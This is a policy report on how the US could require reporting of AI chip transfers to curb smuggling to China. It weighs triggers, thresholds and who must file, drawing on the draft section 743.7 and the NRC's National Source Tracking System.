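# Mandatory reporting of AI chip transfers: how a rule could be designed, enforced and paid for

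## What a chip transfer report is and who has proposed one

An AI chip transfer report is a notice to a government that a particular AI chip, or a computer containing one, has changed owner, holder or location, or that its owner has lost or destroyed it. AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, which data centres use in large numbers to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. Most proposals for mandatory transfer reports are a response to this smuggling. The agency that enforces the restrictions has no reliable way of knowing where the chips should be, so it cannot easily tell when one has gone missing.

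### The export-control terms

That agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose control list gives each type of restricted item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, such as a bare H100, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, such as a server built around eight H100s. In this report, "controlled accelerator" means an item under either entry. BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

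The EAR distinguish three kinds of movement. A shipment of servers from California to Singapore is an export. If the buyer in Singapore sends the servers on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian recipient hands them to a different user in Malaysia, or puts them to a different end use there, that is an in-country transfer. An ordinary sale between two American firms in Texas does not fall into any of these categories. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over all three kinds of movement, as the agency restates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

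Whether one of these movements needs a licence depends on the destination, the user and the use. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a parent in China needs a licence even if it operates elsewhere. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China.

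### One server, from maker to scrap

Nvidia sells the chips for a server with eight H100s to a server builder such as Supermicro or Dell. The builder sells the finished server to an AI laboratory or cloud company, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. On large orders, Nvidia, the builder and the buyer often negotiate together, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). At this stage several parties know where the server is going. Nvidia and the builder have their sales records, and if the shipment needs a licence, BIS has an application that names the buyer.

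Past the distributor, each reseller knows its own customer, but the builder may not know who that customer sells to. BIS relies largely on exporters to screen buyers and report anything suspicious, and has little capacity to check for itself. It carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper put the stock of exported controlled chips at about a million. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

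In practice, officials tend not to know what happens to chips after they are delivered to the first owner. The Information reported one example in 2024, which Grunewald and Fist retell. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find the GPUs in place. Some weeks later the GPUs left for China. Until then, the paperwork showed a Malaysian company buying servers and keeping them in Malaysia. Sending them on to China was a reexport that needed a BIS licence, but smugglers do not apply for licences, and BIS had no other routine way to learn that the servers had moved.

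BIS also hears nothing if the first owner lawfully resells the server two years later to another firm in the same country and the sale needs no licence. The reports that the EAR already require do not fill this gap, because they cover steps near the start of the chain. BIS's *Part 743*, on special reporting, calls for twice-yearly reports on exports of certain items under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among supplier states, but that requirement excludes reexports. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, describes a quarterly report that concerns certain chip designers and covers the manufacturing stage.

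Scrapping is the least visible step. The 2023 CNAS paper estimated that around 5 percent of Nvidia A100s in intensive use fail each year, so data centres are always replacing some. An owner who has sold a working chip to a smuggler can claim that it failed and went to a recycler, and BIS has no running record of the chip to check the claim against.

### How many chips go missing

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had given a 50% chance to a figure above 12,500, assuming a concerted smuggling effort.

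The researchers had no count to work from, so they built a Monte Carlo model, which gave each unknown quantity a range, drew values at random many times and showed the spread of results. The model's main smuggling route runs through shell companies and small resellers. The researchers assumed 38 to 150 vendors, based on press reports of about 70 sellers openly advertising banned GPUs and on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. They assumed each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, or some 118,000 chips a year, which accounts for most of the headline figure. That figure is uncertain because the sales range spans a factor of nearly sixty and depends on a handful of reported deals. In the model's other route, working cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order in bulk and send on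 a large share, but the researchers gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers used it alongside the resellers in 2024.

A later estimate by the research group Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total up to the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent measures computing capacity, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. Counted as individual chips, Epoch's median for 2024 alone was 169,000, not far from the CNAS figure.

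Epoch estimated the total in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. For the diversion estimate, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these for false or overstated allegations, then scaled them up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. For the resale estimate, they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each one sells. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 and the resale method 700,000. The researchers averaged random draws from the two to produce the combined estimate.

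The agreement between CNAS and Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch took its 2024 vendor numbers from Grunewald and Fist. Epoch's diversion estimate is more independent, but two cases supply roughly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though Epoch reads other passages as implying at least half of the servers' total value did. The detection rate is close to a guess, and Epoch gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. A total in the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025 seems likely, but a much more precise figure would not be safe to use.

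The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. According to Bloomberg, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of roughly 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were diverted. But under a transfer-reporting rule, Megaspeed would already have had to tell BIS where the missing GPUs went or be in breach of the rule.

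### Reports, licences, registries and location checks

A reporting requirement leaves the owner free to sell, whereas a licensing requirement means the seller needs permission from BIS before the goods move, which BIS can refuse. The same sale may require both a report and a licence, and Grunewald and Fist designed their reporting rule to operate separately from licensing.

A chip registry is a database of individual chips and their current owners and locations, updated from transfer reports. Without those reports, it would record only each chip's first buyer and become outdated when the chip was resold. The registry is also needed to easily check, by serial number, whether the firm selling a chip is the one that last reported buying it.

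A location check also differs from a report, because it yields evidence from the chip itself or from an inspector who has seen it. A report is only the filer's word, and a smuggler will not file an honest one. But a reporting rule makes a false or missing report an offence in itself. Grunewald and Fist expect small distributors in third countries to comply because a firm that fails to report would face penalties and could lose its access to Nvidia's supply. That is plausible for a distributor with a business to protect, but much less so for a shell company that exists to handle one order.

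### Who has proposed transfer reports

The idea took shape in 2023, when Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a scheme for verifying that developers obey rules on large AI training runs. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report by Grunewald and Aird (2023) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied the idea to export enforcement and urged BIS to keep a registry of current owners outside the United States. Later the same month, the CNAS paper by Fist and Grunewald proposed that owners report resale, destruction and loss, and combined the registry with a programme of random inspections.

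*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, describes a chip registry more broadly, as a general tool for letting governments see who holds large amounts of computing power. Mitt Romney, then a senator, raised a similar idea at a hearing on export enforcement in April 2024. The same year, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, assessed a package that would register chips at manufacture and require a report of each transfer, including whether the US government could implement it.

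Convergence Analysis expected registration at manufacture to be easy, since two or three American vendors supply nearly the whole market. It thought reporting sales between two foreign companies would be harder, because this would need a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It expected allied governments to object. Grunewald and Fist argued instead in June 2025 that BIS could create the duty with its existing powers and budget. Later rule changes support their legal argument. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items now applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Allied governments could still object, and resellers in third countries might not file the reports even if the rule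 required them to.

Unlike the earlier proposals, the June 2025 paper also included a regulation ready for BIS to adopt. Its draft section 743.7 would require the owner of controlled computers to notify BIS when more than 100 of them change location or ownership within three months and a foreign place or party is involved. The owner would list each item by serial number, name the new owner and the operator of the new site, and file by the end of the following month. Grunewald and Fist modelled the text on an existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras.

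### The position in December 2026

US law now contains a partial version of the idea. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence, provided that BIS receives certain reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must submit them.

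This falls well short of the general duty in draft section 743.7. A data centre in Malaysia that transfers its servers to an American-owned operator there can now report the transfer instead of applying for a licence, but it needs a licence to sell them to a Malaysian firm. A sale between two German companies serving German customers requires neither a report nor a licence, so BIS would learn of it only by chance. The rule also imposes one other control after delivery, requiring a licence for a data centre anywhere that begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents, even if its owner had no part in the original export. That requirement controls how the chips are used, but it does not tell BIS who holds them in the meantime.

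The rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its reporting terms may change. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to report chips that stop sending confirmation that they are outside prohibited countries.

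## Choosing the events, chips and quantities that trigger a report

Draft section 743.7 would require a report when more than 100 items under ECCN 4A090 change location or ownership within three months and the change involves a foreign location or entity. Much of the draft's scope depends on Grunewald and Fist's accompanying definitions of "location change" and "ownership change". BIS would have to renumber the section because, by August 2026, 743.7 belonged to a reporting rule on a transistor technology, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Reporting and Notification*.

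### Sales, leases, moves and losses

A location change is any movement of an item from one physical address to another, including a move between two buildings of the same company. A temporary trip for a demonstration or test also counts unless BIS exempts it. An ownership change is any transfer of ownership to another entity, including a gift or a sale to an affiliated company, whether or not the item moves. Loans and leases do not count as ownership changes, because the draft treats them as temporary changes in possession.

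If a Singaporean cloud company sells 150 servers to a Malaysian one, the seller must report the sale, even if the servers stay in the same room. Relocation is defined broadly enough to create a lot of routine paperwork. A company with several buildings in one city could pass the threshold by moving its own equipment between them. Servers sent back to the manufacturer for repair would count when they leave and again when they return, because the draft has no exemption for repairs. Most of these reports would give BIS no information about smuggling, but they would give its inspectors the right address to visit.

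The draft would miss some leases. Suppose the Singaporean company leases its servers in Johor to a Malaysian firm, which takes over the data hall for three years. The owner and the address stay the same, so the draft requires no report. Yet the end user has changed, which the EAR would treat as an in-country transfer, so the draft is narrower here than the existing export rules. If the lease let the Malaysian firm buy the servers for a token sum at the end, it would delay the report by three years. Shipping the servers to China would still trigger a report, but the lease would leave BIS with the wrong idea of who has them. BIS could fix this by also requiring a report whenever someone other than the owner takes possession for more than, say, a month.

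The draft is vague about mergers. It says that a merger or acquisition "may" be an ownership change if a new entity gains control over the item. If an investor buys all the shares in the Malaysian firm, the firm still owns its servers and keeps them at the same address. The drafters probably meant to include this case. A final rule should include it explicitly and specify what share of the votes amounts to control.

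The draft does not mention repossession. When a borrower defaults and the lender takes the servers, ownership changes once title passes, and their location changes if the lender moves them to a warehouse. But a lender may prefer to leave the servers running under a manager until it finds a buyer, in which case nobody has to report until the sale.

The trigger is weakest on loss and destruction. The report form would include a field for whether an item is lost, but losing one would not require anyone to file a report. A stolen server has presumably moved to another address, but the owner does not know which one, and a server missing from an inventory may not have moved at all. The 2023 CNAS proposal made loss and destruction reportable, but the 2025 text dropped them.

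An owner who crushes a server on site changes neither its address nor its owner, so the draft would not require a report. Sending it to a recycler counts as a move, but usually in quantities too small to report. A data centre with 8,000 GPUs and the 5 percent annual failure rate in the 2023 paper would lose 400 GPUs a year, or 100 in three months, and the draft requires a report only above 100. An owner could therefore still pass off smuggled chips as failed ones. It would make more sense to require a report of every loss or destruction, whatever the quantity, and some proof of any destruction.

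### What counts as one item

The figure of 100 means little until BIS defines what counts as one item. Entry 4A090 originally covered computers, electronic assemblies and components, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A server with eight H100s is a computer, so it is one item. A rack such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work as one machine, is probably one item too. But a single accelerator card, a chip mounted on a circuit board, is arguably an electronic assembly and so also one item. A hundred items could therefore contain 100, 800 or 7,200 chips.

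Older editions of the control list dealt with this by stating a unit for each entry. The nearby entry 4A001 used the number of units for computers and the dollar value for electronic assemblies and components. The draft does not state a unit.

Whether BIS counts chips or servers would decide whether the rule applies to smuggling of the size Grunewald and Fist describe. At the midpoint of their model, a vendor in China sells about 130 chips a month, or 390 in three months. A reseller abroad supplying one such vendor would be well above the threshold if BIS counted chips. If BIS counted eight-chip servers, the 390 chips would be only 49 items, and the reseller would never have to file. The largest deals in press reports, of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, would be above the threshold either way.

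The rule should also make clear whether a card counts as an item, because online listings suggest that cards are a large part of the trade. Among the Chinese listings that Grunewald and Fist found, those for servers offered about 1,200 GPUs on average, or 150 eight-GPU servers. Those for cards offered about 400 GPUs on average, which would be 400 items if cards count and none if they don't. Grunewald and Fist warn that this data is patchy and probably unreliable.

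The draft also doesn't specify whose transfers count toward the 100. Since the previous owner has to file, the natural reading is that each owner adds up everything it transfers. A large distributor would then report all its foreign sales, however small each one was. Three shell companies that each bought 100 servers from it would appear in its reports. But if each of them then sent its 100 servers onward, none would have moved *more than* 100, so none would have to report unless BIS added together related companies' transfers.

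The draft does not cover bare chips under entry 3A090, in any quantity. Few end users can use a bare chip, but server builders can. A trigger that names only 4A090 may also miss some finished products. In October 2023, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other control-list entries, for products that belong in those entries for another reason but reach the performance levels of 3A090 or 4A090. A server in one of those paragraphs has a different ECCN from an ordinary AI server, even if both contain the same chips. The rule would be safer if it named both main entries and the .z paragraphs, and counted the chips inside each product.

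### Counting chips, servers, performance or money

BIS could set the threshold in chips, servers, total computing performance or dollars. To compare these options, suppose each threshold is equivalent to 100 servers with eight H100s each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists an H100 at $25,000 and 0.99 petaFLOPS, which is just under a quadrillion calculations a second, at 16-bit precision. The four thresholds are then 100 servers, 800 chips, 792 petaFLOPS and $20 million worth of chips. An older A100 has 0.31 petaFLOPS and costs $7,000, and a GB200 rack has 162 petaFLOPS. Rahman gives no price for the GB200, so the table uses the $28,000 listed for its predecessor, the GH200, which is probably too low.

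| Order | More than 100 servers or racks? | More than 800 chips? | More than 792 petaFLOPS? | More than $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 servers with eight H100s each | Yes (300) | Yes (2,400) | Yes (2,376) | Yes ($60 million) |
| 120 servers with eight A100s each | Yes (120) | Yes (960) | No (300) | No ($6.7 million) |
| 10 GB200 racks | No (10) | No (720) | Yes (1,620) | Yes ($20.2 million) |
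| 1,000 loose H100s | No (0) | Yes (1,000) | Yes (990) | Yes ($25 million) |

The order for 300 servers, the same size as the Malaysian one that The Information reported, requires a report under every method. The methods differ on the other orders. Counting servers works worst, because it requires a report for a batch of ageing A100 servers but not for ten racks with more than five times as much computing power.

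Counting chips is the easiest method to check, because an inspector can compare serial numbers with a list, but an A100 would count the same as a more powerful GB200. A performance threshold fits the purpose of the export controls better, but the rule would have to specify the precision, or a seller could choose whichever gave the smaller figure. An H100, for example, does twice as many calculations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

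Dollar value is the easiest threshold to manipulate. Grunewald and Fist price an H100 at $30,000 rather than $25,000, and at that price $20 million buys 667 chips instead of 800. The Malaysian order was worth $120 million because it was for complete servers sold through a broker; the chips alone would be worth $60 million at Rahman's price. A sale between affiliated companies may have no market price, and a smuggler can put a false figure on the invoice.

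The best rule would probably require a report when a transfer exceeds either a chip count or a performance threshold. Together, the two thresholds would cover all four orders in the table, and an owner could work out both figures from its inventory.

### Where the number 100 came from

The figure of 100 appears to come from section 743.3 of the EAR, the thermal-camera rule on which Grunewald and Fist modelled their text. Exporters must report unlicensed exports to a group of mostly allied countries if they include more than 100 thermal-imaging monoculars or binoculars (BIS, *Thermal imaging camera reporting*).

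The rule had no minimum quantity when BIS introduced it in May 2009. BIS was removing the licence requirement for less powerful cameras going to 36 countries. It explained in the Federal Register (2009) that it wanted reports twice a year to check that the cameras were still reaching suitable users.

BIS added the 100-camera minimum in September 2020, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). It justified the change in one sentence, saying it would reduce the burden on the public and limit reports to "exports of concern". The burden was already small, at about 60 reports a year taking an hour each. BIS did not explain why it chose 100, and it issued the rule without a comment period.

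So the number has no particular connection to AI chips. A hundred thermal binoculars could equip a company of infantry, but a hundred GB200 racks contain 7,200 of the most tightly controlled chips. Grunewald and Fist's draft does improve on the camera rule in one respect, by adding up transfers over three months. Section 743.3 appears to apply the limit to each export separately, so an exporter could send 90 cameras a week and never have to report.

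### Why a fixed threshold ages

Section 743.2, the reporting rule for high-performance computers, shows how quickly a performance threshold can go out of date. The rule began with a defence law for fiscal year 1998. Companies had 30 days to report each export of a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to "Tier 3" countries, which included China (Federal Register, 1998).

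By August 1999, the government had decided that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. It began raising the related threshold for advance notice of some exports to that level, but this did not immediately change the post-shipment reports required by the 1998 law (Federal Register 1999). For a time, exporters therefore had to keep reporting machines that the government no longer thought it could control. By October 2004, BIS guidance put the reporting threshold at 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original, so it had roughly doubled every year.

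Then BIS had to replace the unit itself, because the MTOPS formula exaggerated the performance of computers that worked on short numbers. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS switched to Adjusted Peak Performance, which uses 64-bit calculations. It raised the control level again in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and set another new level in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Both times the president first had to send Congress a report, and the rule followed three to four months later.

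The current text of Section 743.2, in the eCFR's *High performance computers*, sets the reporting threshold at the performance level in control-list entry 4A003.b. The section no longer states its own number, so the threshold changes whenever BIS updates that entry.

Draft section 743.7 uses half of this solution. It refers to entry 4A090 instead of naming particular chips, so the rule would cover new chips as BIS updated the control list. But the limit of 100 servers or racks would stay fixed, so more and more computing power would go unreported as manufacturers put more into each one. The 1998 threshold had the opposite problem, covering more and more ordinary machines as computers improved. A hundred H100 servers have 792 petaFLOPS and a hundred GB200 racks have 16,200, about twenty times as much, but neither shipment would require a report.

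A chip count would become outdated more slowly, since a GB200 chip has only about 2.3 times the performance of an H100. A dollar threshold would need regular changes too. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips deliver 37 percent more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, a fixed sum buys twice as much computing power after a little over two years. BIS could put the threshold in a separate table and commit to reviewing it every year, whichever unit it chose.

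### Older chips and distributed training

Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to transfers made after the rule takes effect. A server exported in 2023 would enter the chip registry only if its owner sold or moved it after that, in a batch large enough to trigger a report.

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this older hardware matters more than it used to. The paper is about distributed training, in which a developer trains one AI model across many separate sites instead of in one large data centre. Rahman built a simulator to test whether a developer could do this with ordinary internet connections and sites too small to need registration under any current proposal. In the simulator, this worked even for models above the size thresholds in existing laws, though at a much higher cost for the largest ones.

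Distributed training is partly an argument for a registry. It wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total, and a registry that covers most of the world's chips would make them harder to collect unnoticed. Rahman recommends a registry for that reason. But recent training methods can combine different types of chip in a single run, so a developer could add older, unregistered chips to newer, registered ones. A regulator who looked only at the registry would then underestimate what the developer could do.

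The paper's cost figures are uncertain because Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times that number. The point about mixed hardware is better supported, since it rests on published experiments. It also applies to a transfer-reporting rule regardless of how well distributed training works, because any total BIS drew from the registry would omit chips that had not moved since the rule began.

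BIS could reduce the problem by requiring a one-time declaration of existing holdings. The 2023 CNAS registry, as Rahman describes it, would have covered possession as well as transfers. Honest owners would probably comply, but smugglers would not, so the records would omit their existing chips until those chips wore out.

Rahman also argues that thresholds should account for memory. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which helps a developer fit a large model onto a small site. The 120 A100 servers in the table have 38 percent of the computing performance of 100 H100 servers but 20 percent more memory. Rahman's proposed limit applies to clusters of chips rather than to sales, so BIS could not simply copy the number. The argument is still a good reason not to rely on performance alone, though a chip count would already cover those servers.

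### Transfers inside the United States

If one American company sells 1,000 servers to another in Texas, the draft requires no report. This is mainly because such a sale falls outside the three kinds of movement that BIS controls, and Grunewald and Fist wanted a rule that needed no new legal authority.

The exclusion leaves a gap at the start of the chain. A smuggler could set up a shell company in the United States, buy servers from an American reseller and ship them abroad. The first event requiring a report would be the export, which the smuggler would not report. If BIS later found one of the servers in China, the registry would not show who had last owned it in the United States. Investigators would have to work forward from Nvidia's sales records, one reseller at a time.

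The draft applies to some sales within the United States, because it covers changes that involve a foreign entity or a foreign location. If a Singaporean company bought 150 servers in Texas and kept them there, the seller would have to report the sale. BIS's power to require this is less clear, since the servers would not have left the country, but it could argue that it needs the information to enforce its export rules. The draft does not define "foreign entity", so it is unclear whether the Singaporean company's American subsidiary would count as one.

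The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, proposed a fully domestic system in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It urged BIS to create a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States. Chip makers would report large purchases, data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and American companies with large clusters would report when they sold a significant number of chips.

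The threshold was far higher than in draft section 743.7. A cluster would count only if it could perform 10^20 operations a second at a single site, which would take about 100,000 H100s. The Future of Life Institute itself thought this might be too high. A cluster of that size could finish in 11 days a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which developers had to report a model to the government. The institute suggested that a threshold one-tenth as large might be better.

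The proposal depended on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. The order was in force only from October 2023 to January 2025. Another president could issue a similar order, but it would be just as easy to revoke, and whether the 1950 law would support a permanent duty to report every large resale is uncertain. To create a lasting requirement, Congress would probably have to pass a law giving BIS or another agency the power to collect reports on domestic sales.

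## Placing the duty on the seller, the buyer or both

Grunewald and Fist give two different answers about who must file a transfer report. The main text of their June 2025 paper puts the duty on anyone who "initiates a transaction", while their draft section 743.7 requires the owner before the transfer to ensure that BIS receives the report.

The party that initiates a sale is often not the previous owner. A buyer usually initiates it by placing an order, and sometimes a broker does so by bringing the two sides together. If BIS later asked why nobody had filed, each side could claim that the other had initiated the deal. The previous owner is easier to identify, because the sales contract shows who held title. The draft's wording would also let that owner pay a distributor or freight company to file, while leaving the owner responsible if the report never arrived.

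### Four ways to assign the duty

A seller knows the buyer's name, the delivery address and, if it scans its stock, the serial numbers. It may not know what the buyer did with the servers after delivery. An honest seller gains little from not reporting beyond avoiding some paperwork, but a seller whose customer looks suspicious may keep a sale it would otherwise lose. BIS can easily reach the first sellers in the chain, which are mostly large manufacturers and their authorised distributors. Each resale tends to pass the duty to a smaller firm that is harder to reach.

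For the 2,400 H100s that went to China through Malaysia, a seller-only rule would have required the supplier to report selling them to the Malaysian shell company. The shell company would have had to report sending the servers on, but it would not have done so. The chip registry would have kept listing the shell company as the owner, just as it would if the servers were still running in Malaysia. Still, BIS would have had a name and a list of serial numbers to work from if any of the chips turned up in China.

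A buyer can read the serial numbers on the machines that arrive and knows where it installed them. But the buyer may be the smuggler, and it may be a newly formed company in a country where BIS has no officers. If it does not file, the registry still lists the chips as the seller's, and BIS cannot tell them apart from unsold stock. A buyer-only rule would work better if buyers needed to be in the registry, for instance to get warranty repairs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a stronger incentive of this kind for AI developers, whose access to the newest chips would depend on following the rules.

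If both the seller and the buyer must report a transfer, one party's report reveals that the other's is missing. A smuggler who buys from an honest distributor must then either confirm receipt, which puts the smuggler on record as the holder, or stay silent, which prompts an inquiry. The method fails if the two collude, because they can both stay silent or file matching false reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar problem between governments and pairs each side's declarations with physical inspections.

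BIS could also require large resales to go through a licensed intermediary, such as an authorised distributor, much as some US states require private gun sales to go through licensed dealers. The intermediary would see both parties' documents and could count the servers. A large enough fee might tempt it to hide a sale, but it would risk its licence, and BIS would have a fairly short list of firms to audit. Smugglers would try to avoid the intermediary, in which case the registry would still list the old owner. They might also recruit an intermediary, much as the buyer in the Malaysian case relied on a broker.

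Dual reporting looks like the best of the four options for catching a dishonest buyer who deals with an honest seller. But it requires twice as many reports, and these can produce many false alarms, as a government system for radioactive materials has shown.

### How the National Source Tracking System works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear materials, tracks the country's more dangerous radioactive sources in a database called the National Source Tracking System. These sources are small sealed capsules of radioactive material used in medicine and industry, and the NRC has put the number in the system at more than 77,000. Congress required a tracking system in 2005, amid fears that terrorists would use such sources in a "dirty bomb". The law allowed seven days to report a change of possession, but the NRC decided that this was too slow, as it explained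 in the Federal Register (2006).

Suppose a manufacturer sells an iridium source to a firm that uses it to inspect welds. The manufacturer gives the source a unique serial number and reports its make, model and radioactivity. Before shipping it, the manufacturer must confirm with the regulator that the customer's licence covers the source. A paper licence is not enough, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

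The manufacturer must then report the transfer by the close of the next business day, under section 20.2207 of the NRC's rules. Its report includes the serial number, the customer's licence number, the shipping date and the estimated arrival date. When the source arrives, the welding inspection firm must report the receipt and name the sender by the close of the next business day. The eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* lists all the required details.

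The radioactive source stays in the manufacturer's inventory in the database until the customer reports receiving it. If the customer hasn't done so five days after the estimated arrival date, the system sends an alert, according to the NRC's *National Source Tracking System Data Transactions Follow Up* (2012).

After that, the firm can move the source between jobs without filing anything, because it keeps possession. Anyone who discovers an error has five business days to correct it. Every January, each licensee also compares its inventory with the database and confirms that the record is right. It must fix mistakes in its own inventory even if another company made them, as the Federal Register notice explains. The record ends permanently when someone takes the source apart or buries it. Loss or theft also ends the record, but that can be reversed if the source turns up again.

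The January check is the main protection when neither the manufacturer nor its customer reports a sale. The source would still be on the manufacturer's list in January, and the manufacturer would have to correct the record or make a false statement. Draft section 743.7 has no annual check, so a chip could stay listed under a former owner for years.

Even in the NRC's system, a receipt does not always independently confirm what was shipped. To avoid exposing workers to radiation, the NRC lets disposal sites leave waste containers closed and copy the sender's description. A warehouse that signs for 150 crates of servers might also copy the description to save time, and smugglers are known to relabel shipments. BIS should therefore require the receiver to read the serial numbers from the servers themselves.

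### What auditors found

In 2006, before the system existed, the NRC's inspector general warned that the analysis behind it relied on unreliable data from a temporary database (Nextgov, *IG*, 2006). Licensees began reporting in early 2009, and the inspector general's auditors returned in 2010.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) found that many transfer records showed a shipment but no receipt. In a December 2009 listing, 106 of 560 transfers (19 percent) had no receipt at least six months after the radioactive source should have arrived. In an April 2010 listing, receipts for 242 of 1,276 transfers (also 19 percent) were at least 30 days overdue. Yet NRC staff told the auditors that nobody had reported a tracked source lost or missing during the audit.

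Some of the missing receipts were in a backlog of paperwork. Others only seemed missing because of typing errors or reports of shipments that had never happened. When the receiver filed first, it also had to enter a placeholder for the shipment, and the sender's report then appeared as a second shipment that nobody had received.

Much of the trouble came from how licensees filed. The NRC had designed the system for online use, but by May 2010 only 41 percent of licensees had anyone with an online account. Nearly half of the licensees the auditors surveyed said they had waited two to six months for access. Most licensees without an account faxed forms, which a contractor typed in. The contractor handled about 70 percent of transactions in December 2009.

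The record later improved. In December 2012, the NRC found just over 30 missing receipts, four of them more than 90 days overdue. By 2026, licensees were filing about 73 percent of their reports online or by uploading data files, according to an NRC paperwork estimate.

BIS could expect a harder start than the NRC, which deals with about a thousand licensed organisations, all in the United States. Many chip buyers are foreign companies that BIS has never dealt with, and BIS would have far more items to track. If owners reported transferring a million chips in a year and 19 percent had no matching receipt, 190,000 chips would appear to be missing, more than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024. Even an error rate of 1 percent would produce 10,000 false leads.

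The system also has a gap, because it covers only the two most dangerous of five categories of source. In 2022, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used counterfeit licences to order from two vendors category 3 sources, which the system does not cover. They did not take delivery. The NRC accepts that the system would not have detected the orders.

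A buyer can combine several weaker radioactive sources into a more dangerous quantity. In 2005, the Department of Energy told GAO that it had recovered sources from many sites where each source was too weak to be covered by the planned tracking system, but together they posed a serious risk. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), the NRC voted not to proceed with a draft rule that would have addressed some of GAO's recommendations on category 3 materials. A bill to require tracking of category 3 sources was still in committee in February 2026.

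### A sale in which the reports disagree

Suppose a Singaporean cloud company sells 150 servers, each with eight H100s, to a Malaysian firm. It reports that all 150 left on 3 March and should arrive on 10 March. On 11 March, the buyer reports receiving 120. The other 30 servers contain 240 H100s, worth $6 million at Rahman's price. What BIS would learn depends on who had to file:

| Who must report | Where the registry places the servers | Does BIS get a warning? |
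|---|---|---|
| Seller only | 150 with the buyer | No |
| Buyer only | 120 with the buyer, 30 with the seller | No, because the seller may have kept 30 |
| Both | 120 with the buyer, 30 with the seller and overdue | Yes, on 15 March if BIS copies the NRC's five-day alert |
| Licensed intermediary that counts the delivery | 120 with the buyer, 30 with the seller | Yes, if it also reports that the contract was for 150 |

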